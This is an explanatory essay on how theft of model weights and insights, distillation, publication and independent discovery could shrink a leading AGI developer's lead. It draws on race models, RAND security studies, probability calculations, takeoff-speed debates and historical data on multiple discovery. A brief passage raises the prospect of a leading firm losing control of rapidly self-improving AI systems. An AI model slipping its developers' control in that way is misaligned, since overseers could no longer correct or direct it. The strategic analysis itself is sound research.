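# How espionage and independent discovery could bring several states or firms to AGI at nearly the same time

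## What near-simultaneous AGI means and what can pass between projects

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Several companies are trying to build it, and governments increasingly care which of them succeeds first. A rival may find the same methods through its own research or steal them, and either would shorten the time that the first developer is the only one with AGI.

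That interval matters because it may affect decisions about safety and war. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states. Qian quotes the passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer. A short lead might also push the leader to cut safety work or deploy early, and it might lead a state to consider a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Much depends on enmity, the term in race models for how much worse a project rates a rival's safe victory than its own.

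### When a lead is small

A project is a firm, state programme or alliance that is trying to build AGI. If a firm is ahead of a rival state programme, its lead is how much earlier it reaches a given capability. Their arrival is near-simultaneous if the programme reaches AGI before the firm can turn its lead into an advantage that the programme cannot undo. Six months may be ample or far too short for the firm to gain such an advantage, depending on how fast capability grows in the meantime and how large an advantage has to be before it becomes irreversible.

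*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how a fixed lag between AI projects can widen into a large gap in capability. It scores the leading AI from 0, a system that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, a system that surpasses human scientists in every field. If F is the score and t the number of months since the start, the score rises each month by about 0.0123 × 10^F × 2^(t/12). This means research at the top of the scale goes ten times as fast as at the bottom for the same computing power, and research capacity doubles every year. The leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1, and about 15 of those months to reach 0.5. The equation implies that a programme that stays six months behind trails by about 0.1 at month 6 and about 0.7 at month 18. Gan's inputs are illustrative, and several come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model does not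 predict how large the gap will be.

Gan also distinguishes the lag from catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stand still and remain ahead. In the model's main case, a programme six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a firm that has stopped, because it has less to learn from the firm as the gap narrows. Claims about "a six-month lead" are therefore hard to compare unless the people making them specify whether they mean lag or catch-up time.

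The irreversible advantage is called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that a small lead provides one. Overpowering everyone else may take a lead of many levels of capability, such as level 30 against level 15, whereas advocates of racing seem to assume that one level is enough. If a large lead is needed, the programme could reach AGI well after the firm but before the firm had gained a decisive strategic advantage.

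One objection is that AI which improves AI might turn a lead of a few months into a lead of fifteen levels, much as Gan's curve suggests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid growth also makes the leading firm more likely to lose control of its own systems, in which case no human group holds the advantage. That lowers the odds that anyone wins outright, but it doesn't bring the second project closer to the first, so a fast enough takeoff might still make near-simultaneous arrival rare.

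Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define AGI more strictly, as a system that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The firm could meet the looser definition well before this one, and its lead could differ between the two dates.

### Six routes from one project to another

The programme can close the distance in six ways.

| Route | What the programme obtains | Standing |
|---|---|---|
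| Independent discovery | The same method, usually worked out from shared earlier research | Lawful |
| Theft of model weights | The learned numbers that make up a trained model | Espionage |
| Theft of algorithmic insights | Techniques and design know-how | Espionage |
| Unauthorised distillation | Answers from the firm's model, for use as training material | Disputed |
| Open publication | Papers, code and sometimes weights | Lawful |
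| Movement of staff | Skill and judgement in people's heads | Lawful, unless the person takes or reveals secrets |

Espionage means obtaining an owner's secrets by covert or deceptive means. American trade-secret law similarly treats theft, bribery and breach of a duty of secrecy as improper ways to obtain a secret, but it leaves rivals free to derive the same thing independently or to reverse-engineer a product. A researcher who leaves a firm may take general skill to a new employer, but not the firm's files or the secrets she has promised to keep. It is often hard to say which parts of her knowledge are general skill and which are secrets.

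Unauthorised distillation is the most awkward case because the programme trains its own model on answers from the firm's model against the firm's wishes, yet may get those answers through the same service as any paying customer. Anthropic has been strengthening its defences against what it regards as attacks, while several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

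Whether a rival obtains an idea legally or illegally makes no difference to the length of the lead, but it does affect what the leading firm can do. The firm can hinder theft with better security and can choose to publish less, but neither measure stops the rival's own scientists from having the same idea.

In practice the routes overlap. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that weights can reveal some of the methods used to train them. Outsiders can also infer certain insights from a product's behaviour. Their example is the idea of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Competitors could easily notice this idea and reverse-engineer it. A programme that sees such a product on sale and builds its own version has stolen nothing, but its discovery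 is not quite independent, since it knew in advance that the approach works.

Publication can transfer almost anything in the table. A developer that releases a model with open weights makes public what a thief would otherwise have to steal. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that open models and openly available training techniques will help other nations catch up with the United States. The leading firm also gains from openness, because no single developer makes every discovery first, and some of what it learns from others' papers lengthens its lead.

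### What weights, insights and outputs are worth

If the programme copies the firm's weights, it has a working model as soon as it can load them onto enough chips. It can use the model as it is or fine-tune it (train it a little further for a particular purpose) without doing any of the research that produced it. But the copy does not improve by itself, so when the firm trains a successor, the programme is behind again unless it steals that model too or has learned to build its own.

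An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build or run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include model architectures, training methods, ways to improve a model after its main training, and tricks for running it efficiently. A programme that obtains an insight doesn't get a working model, but it can apply the insight to every model it later trains on its own machines. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge some insights more valuable than any single model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had obtained the core techniques before their publication could have made every later language model it built much more useful.

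Researchers express such gains in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. According to estimates cited in the RAND study, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models fell by half about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A year of progress in methods therefore raised effective compute nearly as much as tripling the number of chips. If the firm has three times the programme's chips and is also a year ahead in methods, its effective compute is roughly nine times the programme's. If all of that year's methods leaked, the ratio would fall to three, even if the programme bought no more chips.

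Some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, because a better technique may replace the insight or another team may find it unaided. Independent discovery therefore limits what theft can achieve. If a programme would have worked out a method within four months anyway, stealing it gives the programme access at most four months sooner.

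The programme can use the outputs of the firm's model to build a partial imitation through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, with or without permission. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. A programme that distils the firm's model gets a system that resembles it on the kinds of question the programme asked, but does not get the weights or the recipe. The firm can also limit what can be copied, for instance by hiding the model's chain of thought, the written working that precedes an answer. Tom's Hardware, relaying a report in The Information, describes DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, as struggling with such obstacles. Even so, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that distillation could eliminate a substantial part of a leader's lead, and the programme can attempt it without a break-in.

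The contrast between weights and insights fits today's models better than it would fit AGI. A stolen system that could match the firm's own staff at AI research would produce new insights for whoever ran it, so stealing one file would give the thief a finished model and much of the ability to build the next. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hint at this when they remark that AI systems may supply some of the expertise a thief needs to host a stolen model.

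### What the recipient must already have

Carrying out a stolen training recipe requires chips, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that an actor without them can still sell the recipe, pass it to a better-equipped partner or use it to fix a specific weakness. The state programme in the example probably has money and staff, but chips may be harder to get.

The number of chips a programme needs depends on what it obtains. Running one copy of a stolen model takes far less hardware than training a model of the same size, although running thousands of copies as researchers would take a great deal. An insight about training is of little use without a large cluster to train on. Distillation supplies some of the training data, but the programme still needs the computing power to train on it. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu delayed releases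 because it had lost access to advanced chips. Tom's Hardware also reports that DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips and rewriting its software libraries to suit them. A programme making the same switch would also have to adapt any stolen code written for Nvidia's hardware.

The programme also needs tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people hold but have not written down. The firm's complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, but these will not include every failed attempt or the reason an engineer preferred one setting to another. The programme has to relearn these things or hire somebody who knows them. The movement of staff is therefore more important than it looks in the table, because a recruit can make sense of material that the programme already holds.

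Tacit knowledge doesn't protect everything, because some of the most valuable insights are small. Experts consulted by the RAND researchers thought that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, is the kind of idea that could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's value and how easily its owner can defend it. How much tacit knowledge slows the programme will depend on whether the firm's advantage lies mainly in a few compact ideas or in accumulated skill in making a huge system work, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

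### Who is at the frontier

At the start of December 2026, three American companies share the lead, and their order depends on the test. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new top models in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index with 65 points, against 47 for the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The index is a composite of tests that Artificial Analysis (2026) revised in late October. Fable 5.2 leads only at its maximum setting; one step lower, the top models tie at 62, according to the newsletter post *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra comes first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 professional tasks, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon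 tops the Arena ranking, which is based on users' blind votes. The highest Chinese entry there is Moonshot's older Kimi K3, in 22nd place, though Alibaba's Qwen4 Max ranks ninth on Arena's separate list for web front-end work, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Chinese developers are months behind on most such measures, but all of these rankings cover released models, so they are weak evidence of what any company is running internally.

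## Calculations of how each route shortens a lead

When several projects are close to AGI, the length of the leader's lead depends partly on chance. A rival could discover the missing method early or late, and a spy could steal it before then. The worked examples use simple probability to combine these chances. Nobody knows the true rates of discovery or theft for AGI, so the inputs are illustrative and chosen mainly to keep the arithmetic easy.

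### Independent discovery

Suppose AGI depends on one missing method, and n equally able projects look for it separately. Each has the same chance of success every month, no matter how long it has been looking. The time each project needs then follows an exponential distribution with a mean of T months.

When the first project succeeds, n − 1 others are still looking. Their past effort brings them no closer, because the monthly chance never changes, so each still needs T months on average. The second discovery, however, comes from whichever of them is quickest. Each succeeds at a rate of 1/T a month, all of them together at a rate of (n − 1)/T, and the average wait is the inverse of that combined rate:

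expected gap between first and second = T / (n − 1)

If five projects work independently and their times to AGI are exponentially distributed with a mean of 24 months, the gap between the first and second to finish averages 24/4 = 6 months, because four projects are still running when the first finishes. The gap is also exponentially distributed, so it has a 1 − e^(−3/6), or about 39%, chance of being shorter than three months and about a 14% chance of exceeding a year. The average gap would be 24 months with two projects and three months with nine.

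The expected gap does not depend on the leader's speed. If four followers each need 48 months on average, even an exceptionally quick leader has an expected lead of 12 months.

An exponential distribution probably makes the gap too long, because it spreads the dates very widely. Real projects use the same published research, buy similar chips and hire from the same universities. Suppose all five must first wait 18 months for something they share, such as a new generation of chips or a published result, and each then needs a further 6 months on average. The mean date is still 24 months away, but the expected gap falls to 6/4 = 1.5 months, and the chance of a gap under three months rises to 86%. If the five dates instead follow a bell curve, the expected gap between the first two is about two-thirds of the standard deviation, so a standard deviation of three months also gives a short gap, of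 two months.

Wide disagreement about when AGI will arrive is poor evidence of a long gap between projects. Forecasters may be unsure whether it will take three years or twenty because nobody knows how hard the problem is. A harder problem would delay all the projects together without changing the gap between them.

The calculation errs in the other direction if AGI requires many methods instead of one. A project with better staff or more chips will tend to find each method earlier, and if it keeps them secret, its advantages add up. Chance differences between equal projects partly cancel over many steps, but a persistent difference in ability does not. Historical evidence is needed to tell whether past inventors came as close together as the shared-work example suggests.

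### Theft

Espionage gives the follower a second way to catch up. In the earlier example of a leading firm and a trailing state programme, the programme catches up with the firm's discovery when its own scientists find the method or when it has stolen the method and learned to use it, whichever comes first. If L is the lag from its own research, S the delay before a successful theft and u the time needed to put the stolen method to use, the actual lag is the smaller of L and S + u.

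Suppose, for example, that L and S are exponentially distributed with means of 12 and 6 months, and that u is 3 months. The expected lag then has two parts.

Theft cannot help in the first three months, because even an immediate theft takes that long to use. The programme's expected wait during this period is 12 × (1 − e^(−3/12)), or about 2.7 months, which is less than three because its own scientists sometimes succeed before the period ends. There is a 78% chance that they have not succeeded by then. After that, both routes are open and their rates add up to 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4 a month, so the remaining wait averages four months. The total expected wait is 2.7 + 0.78 × 4, or about 5.8 months.

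Theft therefore cuts the expected lag roughly in half, from 12 months to 5.8, although in 48% of cases the programme's own scientists still make the discovery before its spies steal it. Because the scientists so often succeed first, better security has a limited effect. Doubling the average theft delay to 12 months would raise the expected lag only to 7.3 months. If the spies already had full access on the day of the firm's discovery, the lag would be about 2.7 months.

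The programme's gain depends heavily on how far behind it would otherwise be. The following illustration changes only the mean lag from its own research.

| Mean lag without theft (months) | Expected lag with theft (months) | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| 48 | 7.9 | 40.1 |

Theft saves a close rival almost no time. The last row probably overstates the years a distant rival would gain, because a programme four years behind would probably need more than three months to use what it stole. If it needed a year, its expected lag would be about 15 months.

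Other competitors also reduce the importance of theft. In the example with five equal projects, the second project reaches AGI six months after the leader on average, even if nobody steals. If one of the four followers also spies, with the same delays as the state programme, the expected gap falls to 4.2 months.

These figures treat theft and research as independent, but the two may be linked. A state with excellent engineers is likely to be good both at finding the method and at using a stolen copy. Theft then speeds up programmes that would have found the method soon anyway, so it saves less time on average. On the other hand, the calculation ignores partial thefts, which may still help a programme's scientists find the rest of the method.

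After catching up once, the programme can also fall behind again. Suppose it steals the firm's weights, gets the model running three months later and then improves it half as fast as the firm improves its own. It is three months behind when the copy starts to run, and its lag grows by half a month every month, so 18 months later it is a year behind again. If it stole the latest model every 12 months, its lag would swing between three and nine months.

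Gan's model of a leader and a follower has the same property, even though the follower never stops learning from the leader. In the version with constant speeds, the leader advances at speed ν and the follower's own research advances at a slower speed a. The follower also closes a fixed share δ of the gap each month through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. The gap settles at (ν − a)/δ, where diffusion offsets the leader's faster research. A single theft of weights would briefly close the gap but would not change ν, a or δ, so the gap would grow back towards its old size. At Gan's fitted value for δ, 10.6% a month, half the gap would return in about six and a half months.

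In the main case, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace at equal capability, and 81% of its initial progress comes from diffusion. Gan derives these numbers from an assumed lag and catch-up time, and they are sensitive to both. In the constant-speed version with a catch-up time of 12 months, diffusion accounts for 94% of the follower's progress if the lag is four months, but 58% if it is eight. A follower would keep the benefit of a theft for longer if it could do more of its own research, or if it stole an AGI able to do AI research.

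### Compute and the value of stolen insights

To express stolen insights in months, one has to know how much of AI progress comes from methods and how much from chips. To the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add roughly fivefold growth in the training compute of frontier models. Together the two raise effective compute about fifteenfold a year. An advantage of any size then converts into months of total progress as follows:

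months = 12 × ln(advantage) / ln 15

A year of insights gives a threefold advantage, which is equivalent to a lead of 12 × ln 3 / ln 15, or about 5 months. A tenfold deficit in compute adds about 10 months. A programme that is a year behind in methods and has a tenth of the firm's compute therefore trails by about 15 months, and stealing every insight from that year would cut the gap to about 10. Theft cannot close the rest, because the firm has not yet found any further methods to steal. The programme's scientists would have to be about two years ahead of the firm's to make up for the missing chips with methods alone.

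The balance between stolen insights and compute depends on the assumed growth rates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and adds a further factor for improvements made after a model's main training, such as better prompting and the use of software tools. It cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that these are worth another threefold a year. If a spy can steal them too, a year's insights are worth about 7 months of progress, and a tenfold compute deficit causes a delay of about 7.5 months. The paper also reports a 90% interval for compute growth of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year for 2022 to 2024. If algorithms improve threefold a year, and the later improvements are left out, a tenfold deficit causes a delay of about 18 months at the low end of that range and 8 at the high end.

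All of these conversions simplify heavily. They assume that both trends continue steadily, that a method helps a small project as much as a large one, and that AGI depends only on effective compute and isn't limited by data or staff. They also leave out the time needed to put an insight to use. Finally, they assume that the programme's compute grows as fast as the firm's. If the programme's compute grew threefold a year while the firm's grew fivefold, the programme would fall behind by a further 2.3 months each year, even if it stole every new method immediately.

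DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, from around the start of 2025, are only limited evidence that a compute deficit sets a follower back much less than this. They came close to leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute and budget, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly credit algorithmic innovations, including distillation. But the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run left out earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The case shows that a follower can build one competitive model cheaply, but not that it can do the research for every later model with a tenth of the chips. In Gan's model, giving the follower as much compute as the leader cuts its catch-up time from 12 months to 4.4.

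Legal routes have the same limit. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more projects can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model each year. This also benefits the leader, which can afford a better model by the time a smaller project can afford to match its earlier one.

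The delay can be long if budgets stand still. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips double in performance per dollar every two years, the rate that Pilz and colleagues report for AI hardware, a project with a tenth of the leader's budget would match the leader's earlier performance after about 19 months. The largest developers have raised their budgets faster than others, which widens the gap. They have also become more secretive. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost no such details for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues conclude that such advances now spread only through leaks or parallel innovation, so developers that are behind must rely more on theft and independent discovery for what they used to learn from publications.

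The leader loses this protection where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a developer can't gain much of an advantage by spending more. As the leader nears such a ceiling, it benefits less and less from the performance effect, while the access effect continues to help everyone else.

The value of a lead in AGI depends on how much the leader can still gain after reaching it. If AGI itself brings most of the strategic benefit, the access effect may let a second project reach it before the first has made its advantage permanent. The leader's larger budget still matters if systems far beyond AGI are much more powerful. Pilz and colleagues add that even a small margin may bring outsized rewards where people compete directly, as in financial trading or a lawsuit, and military competition may be similar.

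### Automated research and the speed of takeoff

All the lags so far are in calendar months, but AI that does AI research could change how much progress happens in a month. If progress sped up tenfold, a 4-month lag would contain as much progress as 40 months at the old pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates such a speed-up by compressing the twentieth century, so that the Second World War lasts about seven months and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. A rival a few months behind would then face weapons that, at the old pace, would have been years ahead of its own.

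Whether the lead grows in this way depends on who speeds up and when. If the programme follows the firm's path exactly four months later, including the acceleration, its lag stays at four months and the difference in capability grows tenfold. If only the firm speeds up, the difference grows each month by nine months of progress at the old rate. If both speed up together, because most advances reach both of them, the difference stays the same and the programme can cover it in 0.4 months, or about 12 days.

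The case in which everyone speeds up resembles what many people expect of a gradual transition. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes their view that trade and stolen technology would spread each advance among many projects, so some rivals would always be only slightly weaker than the front-runner, and coalitions could offset its advantage. Kokotajlo argued that one project might still come to dominate, but he later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of his key arguments had an important flaw.

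The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for a single winner in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He compares the lag between the first project and the second with the duration of takeoff, the passage from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. According to Katja Grace's chapter summary, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Bostrom draws on historical cases in which the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. He defines a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026). The first project would therefore normally finish a fast takeoff before the second had begun, while in a slow takeoff the second would stay close behind throughout. A moderate takeoff could have either outcome because it lasts about as long as a typical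 lag.

A three-month lead gives the first project a much larger advantage in capability when takeoff is short. Suppose capability grows a thousandfold during takeoff, at a steady exponential rate, and the second project follows the same path three months later. When the first project finishes, it is 1.2 times as capable as the second if takeoff lasts ten years, 5.6 times if it lasts one year, and about 180 times if it lasts four months. Accelerating growth would widen the difference further, as Bostrom points out and as Gan's curve showed.

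Espionage does not necessarily let the second project catch up. Bostrom also argues that a rival able to watch the leader closely would need time to switch to the better approach. This is the delay u in the theft calculation. There it was three months, a modest part of the lag, but a fast takeoff would be over in less time than that, even if the theft itself were instantaneous. One commenter on Grace's post objected that a government with access to the leader's code could just run it. That would greatly shorten the delay if the government had suitable hardware ready and recognised in time that its own approach was losing.

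In a contribution to the same post, AI researcher Paul Christiano disputes the premise. He argues that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considers conceivable but unlikely. Staying ahead of the nearest rival takes a much smaller rise, so his argument is stronger against world domination than against a long lead. It is also weaker when the leading project already controls a sizeable share of the world's AI chips. Grace similarly observes that, at the start of takeoff, the outside world must be improving about as fast as the project as long as most of the project's improvement comes from outside.

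In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) replies to Bostrom that rivals may make their own breakthroughs and that the leader may run into diminishing returns. If growth is exponential at first and then flattens, those behind gain on the leader. Even perfect secrecy cannot prevent either development. Both replies depend on timing. In the five-project example, an independent discovery takes six months on average, and a firm that alone had sped up tenfold would make five years' worth of progress in that time. Diminishing returns help the followers only if they set in before the leader's advantage becomes irreversible.

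There are also reasons to doubt a general tenfold speed-up. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) models how much greater intelligence speeds up the search for productive actions. When the remaining tasks are easy, even an agent that acts at random does well, so superintelligence is only 1.8 times as fast. Hard tasks require researchers to choose between many hypotheses, and in the physical world this means running experiments that take time however clever the researcher is. This objection is weaker for AI research, because most of its experiments run on computers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also predicts that computer science will speed up more than drug development or particle physics. A leader might therefore pull far ahead in software within months but still need years to turn that lead into weapons or factories.

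Economic effects could also sustain a lead. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* models a leading and a following economy with separate gaps in the quality of their technology, how intensively they use it and their hardware. Under some conditions the technological lead is temporary, while under others the differences widen and the follower becomes less and less able to compete. A programme that had stolen the leading firm's best methods would close the gap in quality, but it would still have to build the hardware and put the technology to use.

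## The historical record of independent discovery

In the worked examples, the gap between the first project and the second ranged from a few weeks to two years, mostly because the examples made different assumptions about the projects. History provides a partial check, since sociologists have collected cases of independent discovery for more than a century. They call a discovery that two or more people make independently a "multiple" and one that only one person makes a "singleton".

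### Three lists and the gaps in them

In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas of Columbia University published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", which lists 148 multiples, or discoveries and inventions made independently by more than one person. The cases run from 1420 to 1901, according to *Progression of the Inevitable*, and include the calculus of Newton and Leibniz. A footnote quoted in Bikard's *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge* (2013) explains that Ogburn and Thomas took the cases from histories of science and followed the general practice where historians disagreed.

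The sociologist Robert Merton reported 264 cases of independent discovery in "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery" (1961). He and Elinor Barber had compiled them from historical sources, but they published neither the list nor a detailed account of their method. In 1979, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton compiled a list of 579 cases. He included any case that at least one source mentioned and no other contradicted, and he checked his results on a shorter list of cases with two sources.

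Many of these discoveries were only loosely simultaneous. Most of Ogburn and Thomas's cases fell within the same decade, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*. In Merton's 1961 breakdown, the discoveries came within a year of each other in about 20% of multiples, within two years in another 18%, and ten or more years apart in 34%. The median gap on his list was therefore between two and ten years.

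In a passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, Merton concluded from such cases that all discoveries are in principle multiples and that singletons are the exceptions that need explaining. Some of Henry Cavendish's results, for example, stayed unknown until after his death, and other scientists rediscovered them independently. On this view, a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people pay attention to the problem.

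### Chance and shared conditions

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed that chance could produce a similar pattern. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. The number of hands on each apple follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent random events coincide. If the average is m hands per apple, the share of apples with exactly k hands is e^(−m) × m^k / k!. Here m = 1, so about 368 apples get no hands, 368 get one, and 264 get two or more.

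| Independent discoverers | Price's model, per 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 17 |

The totals are identical only by coincidence, because Price could have imagined any number of apples. The evidence is the shape of the distribution, which fits well except that Merton's list has more discoveries with five or more discoverers than the model predicts, as one would expect if some problems attracted far more people than others.

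Simonton reports in his *Abstracts 1-199* that the Poisson model predicted almost all the variation in both older lists. He inferred that scientific progress is largely indeterminate, since the same model implies that many possible discoveries are never made. His 1979 study, which also covered 789 scientists and inventors, found the most support for chance, followed by the zeitgeist (the shared state of knowledge and culture).

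The two explanations are compatible. Shared conditions can determine m, the average number of people who succeed, while chance determines who they are. The model implies that, among discoveries somebody makes, a second person also makes about 2.5% if m is 0.05, 42% if m is 1, and 84% if m is 3. The lists don't show which value is typical, because they leave out failures and discoveries that only one person made. The model also doesn't include time, so it can't be used to predict whether the second discoverer comes a week or a decade later.

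Communication also affects the number of multiples, because people usually stop looking for something once they hear that it has been found. The sociologists Brannigan and Wanner, whose work Bikard summarises, therefore treated multiples as failures of communication. They argued that as communication improves, multiples should become rarer and the discoveries in each should come closer together. Secrecy among AGI projects would lead to more duplicated discoveries, but with longer gaps between them.

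### Objections to the lists

Several scholars have denied that the discoveries on these lists were the same. The economist Jacob Schmookler complained that Ogburn and Thomas had confused a class of inventions with its members, since Morse's telegraph was not the same invention as Cooke and Wheatstone's. Elkana argued that the supposed co-discoverers of energy conservation had given different answers to different problems. Patinkin similarly argued that the economists said to have anticipated Keynes had included parts of his theory in their work, but not as its central message.

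Differences in design between independent inventions matter a lot for the history of ideas but less for AGI. Two telegraphs with different mechanisms both carry messages, and a second AGI would end the leader's monopoly even if its design were entirely different.

Doubts about independence are more damaging. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently began only after obtaining and reverse-engineering a sample of Goodyear's rubber. Peter Durand seems to have simply patented Nicolas Appert's method of preserving food. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* gives both examples and concedes that it is often impossible to be sure who knew what. A list that includes such cases mixes independent discovery with copying, and a leading project could at least try to prevent copying.

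The lists also include only coincidences, so they show that multiples happen but not how often, as Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* He therefore looks for studies that start from all the work in a field. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. But only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model in a shared database before publication, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Patents give a far lower figure. American patent examiners decided 1,329 disputes between rival inventors from 1998 to 2014, or about 0.02% of successful applications.

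Important ideas attract more people. In the structural biology data, the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Historic inventions often had more than one inventor working independently. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* examines about 190 inventions from a Wikipedia timeline, dated between 1800 and 1970. In 105 cases, more than one person had described a workable idea or made a serious attempt, and in 72 cases (38%), more than one had succeeded or come close. Lemley's claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost all significant new technologies have near-simultaneous independent inventors would imply a much higher share.

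Even an idea that is very likely to be rediscovered can take years to be found again. Clancy supposes that an important idea has a 10% chance each year of being discovered by someone else. The chance of rediscovery within twenty years would then be 88%, but the average wait would be about ten years. There is thus much better evidence that important discoveries seldom depend on one person than that a second person makes them within months.

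### Idea twins

Bikard's thesis relies on the judgement of working scientists, rather than historians, to identify simultaneous discoveries. When two teams deserve credit for the same discovery, later papers tend to cite them together, often in the same parenthesis. His algorithm looks for pairs of papers that are cited together in this way, share no authors and appeared no more than one calendar year apart.

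He began with 42,106 articles published between 2000 and 2010 in 15 leading journals. Their references yielded 449,417 candidate pairs of papers with enough citations to analyse. For each pair, he divided the number of articles that cited both papers by the number that cited at least one. If 60 articles cite the first paper, 50 cite the second and 40 cite both, the result is 40/70, or 57%. Only 2,320 pairs scored above 50%. He then used a program to check whether the citing articles named the two papers side by side, and ended up with 578 simultaneous discoveries by 1,246 teams.

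Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, made public a larger dataset, with 10,927 pairs of papers. Users can set their own threshold for what counts as a twin, as he explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*. They can base it on the rate of shared citation, the similarity of the texts, the number of months between publications, or whether a journal printed the papers back to back.

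Bikard's method tests more strictly than any historian's list whether two discoveries are the same. It is not a stricter test of independence, since two teams without a common author may still have met at conferences. It also can't measure the usual gap between discoverers, because Bikard excluded any pair more than a calendar year apart.

His thesis includes 39 cases in which a university and a company made the same discovery. The company teams went on to produce more than three times as many inventions from these discoveries as the university teams did. Two projects that reach AGI at about the same time may likewise differ greatly in what they do with it.

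### What isolation does

Scientists in Bikard's data read the same journals, whereas AGI projects increasingly keep their methods secret. The First World War created a similar barrier. In a study Clancy describes, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The two sides stopped making the same discoveries in parallel, and the titles of their papers grew less alike every year until the war ended.

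Soviet and American mathematics also diverged during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when, around 1990, a Soviet colleague told him how much work Soviet scientists had done on such questions. But these mathematicians were free to choose their problems, while rival AGI projects all pursue the same goal. Secret programmes with a common goal are therefore a closer comparison.

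### Public-key cryptography

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages once had to share a secret key beforehand. In public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes one key that anybody can use to encrypt a message and keeps secret the second key needed to decrypt it. James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in an internal report of January 1970 that such a system was possible in principle. Neither he nor his colleagues found a practical way to build one for more than three years.

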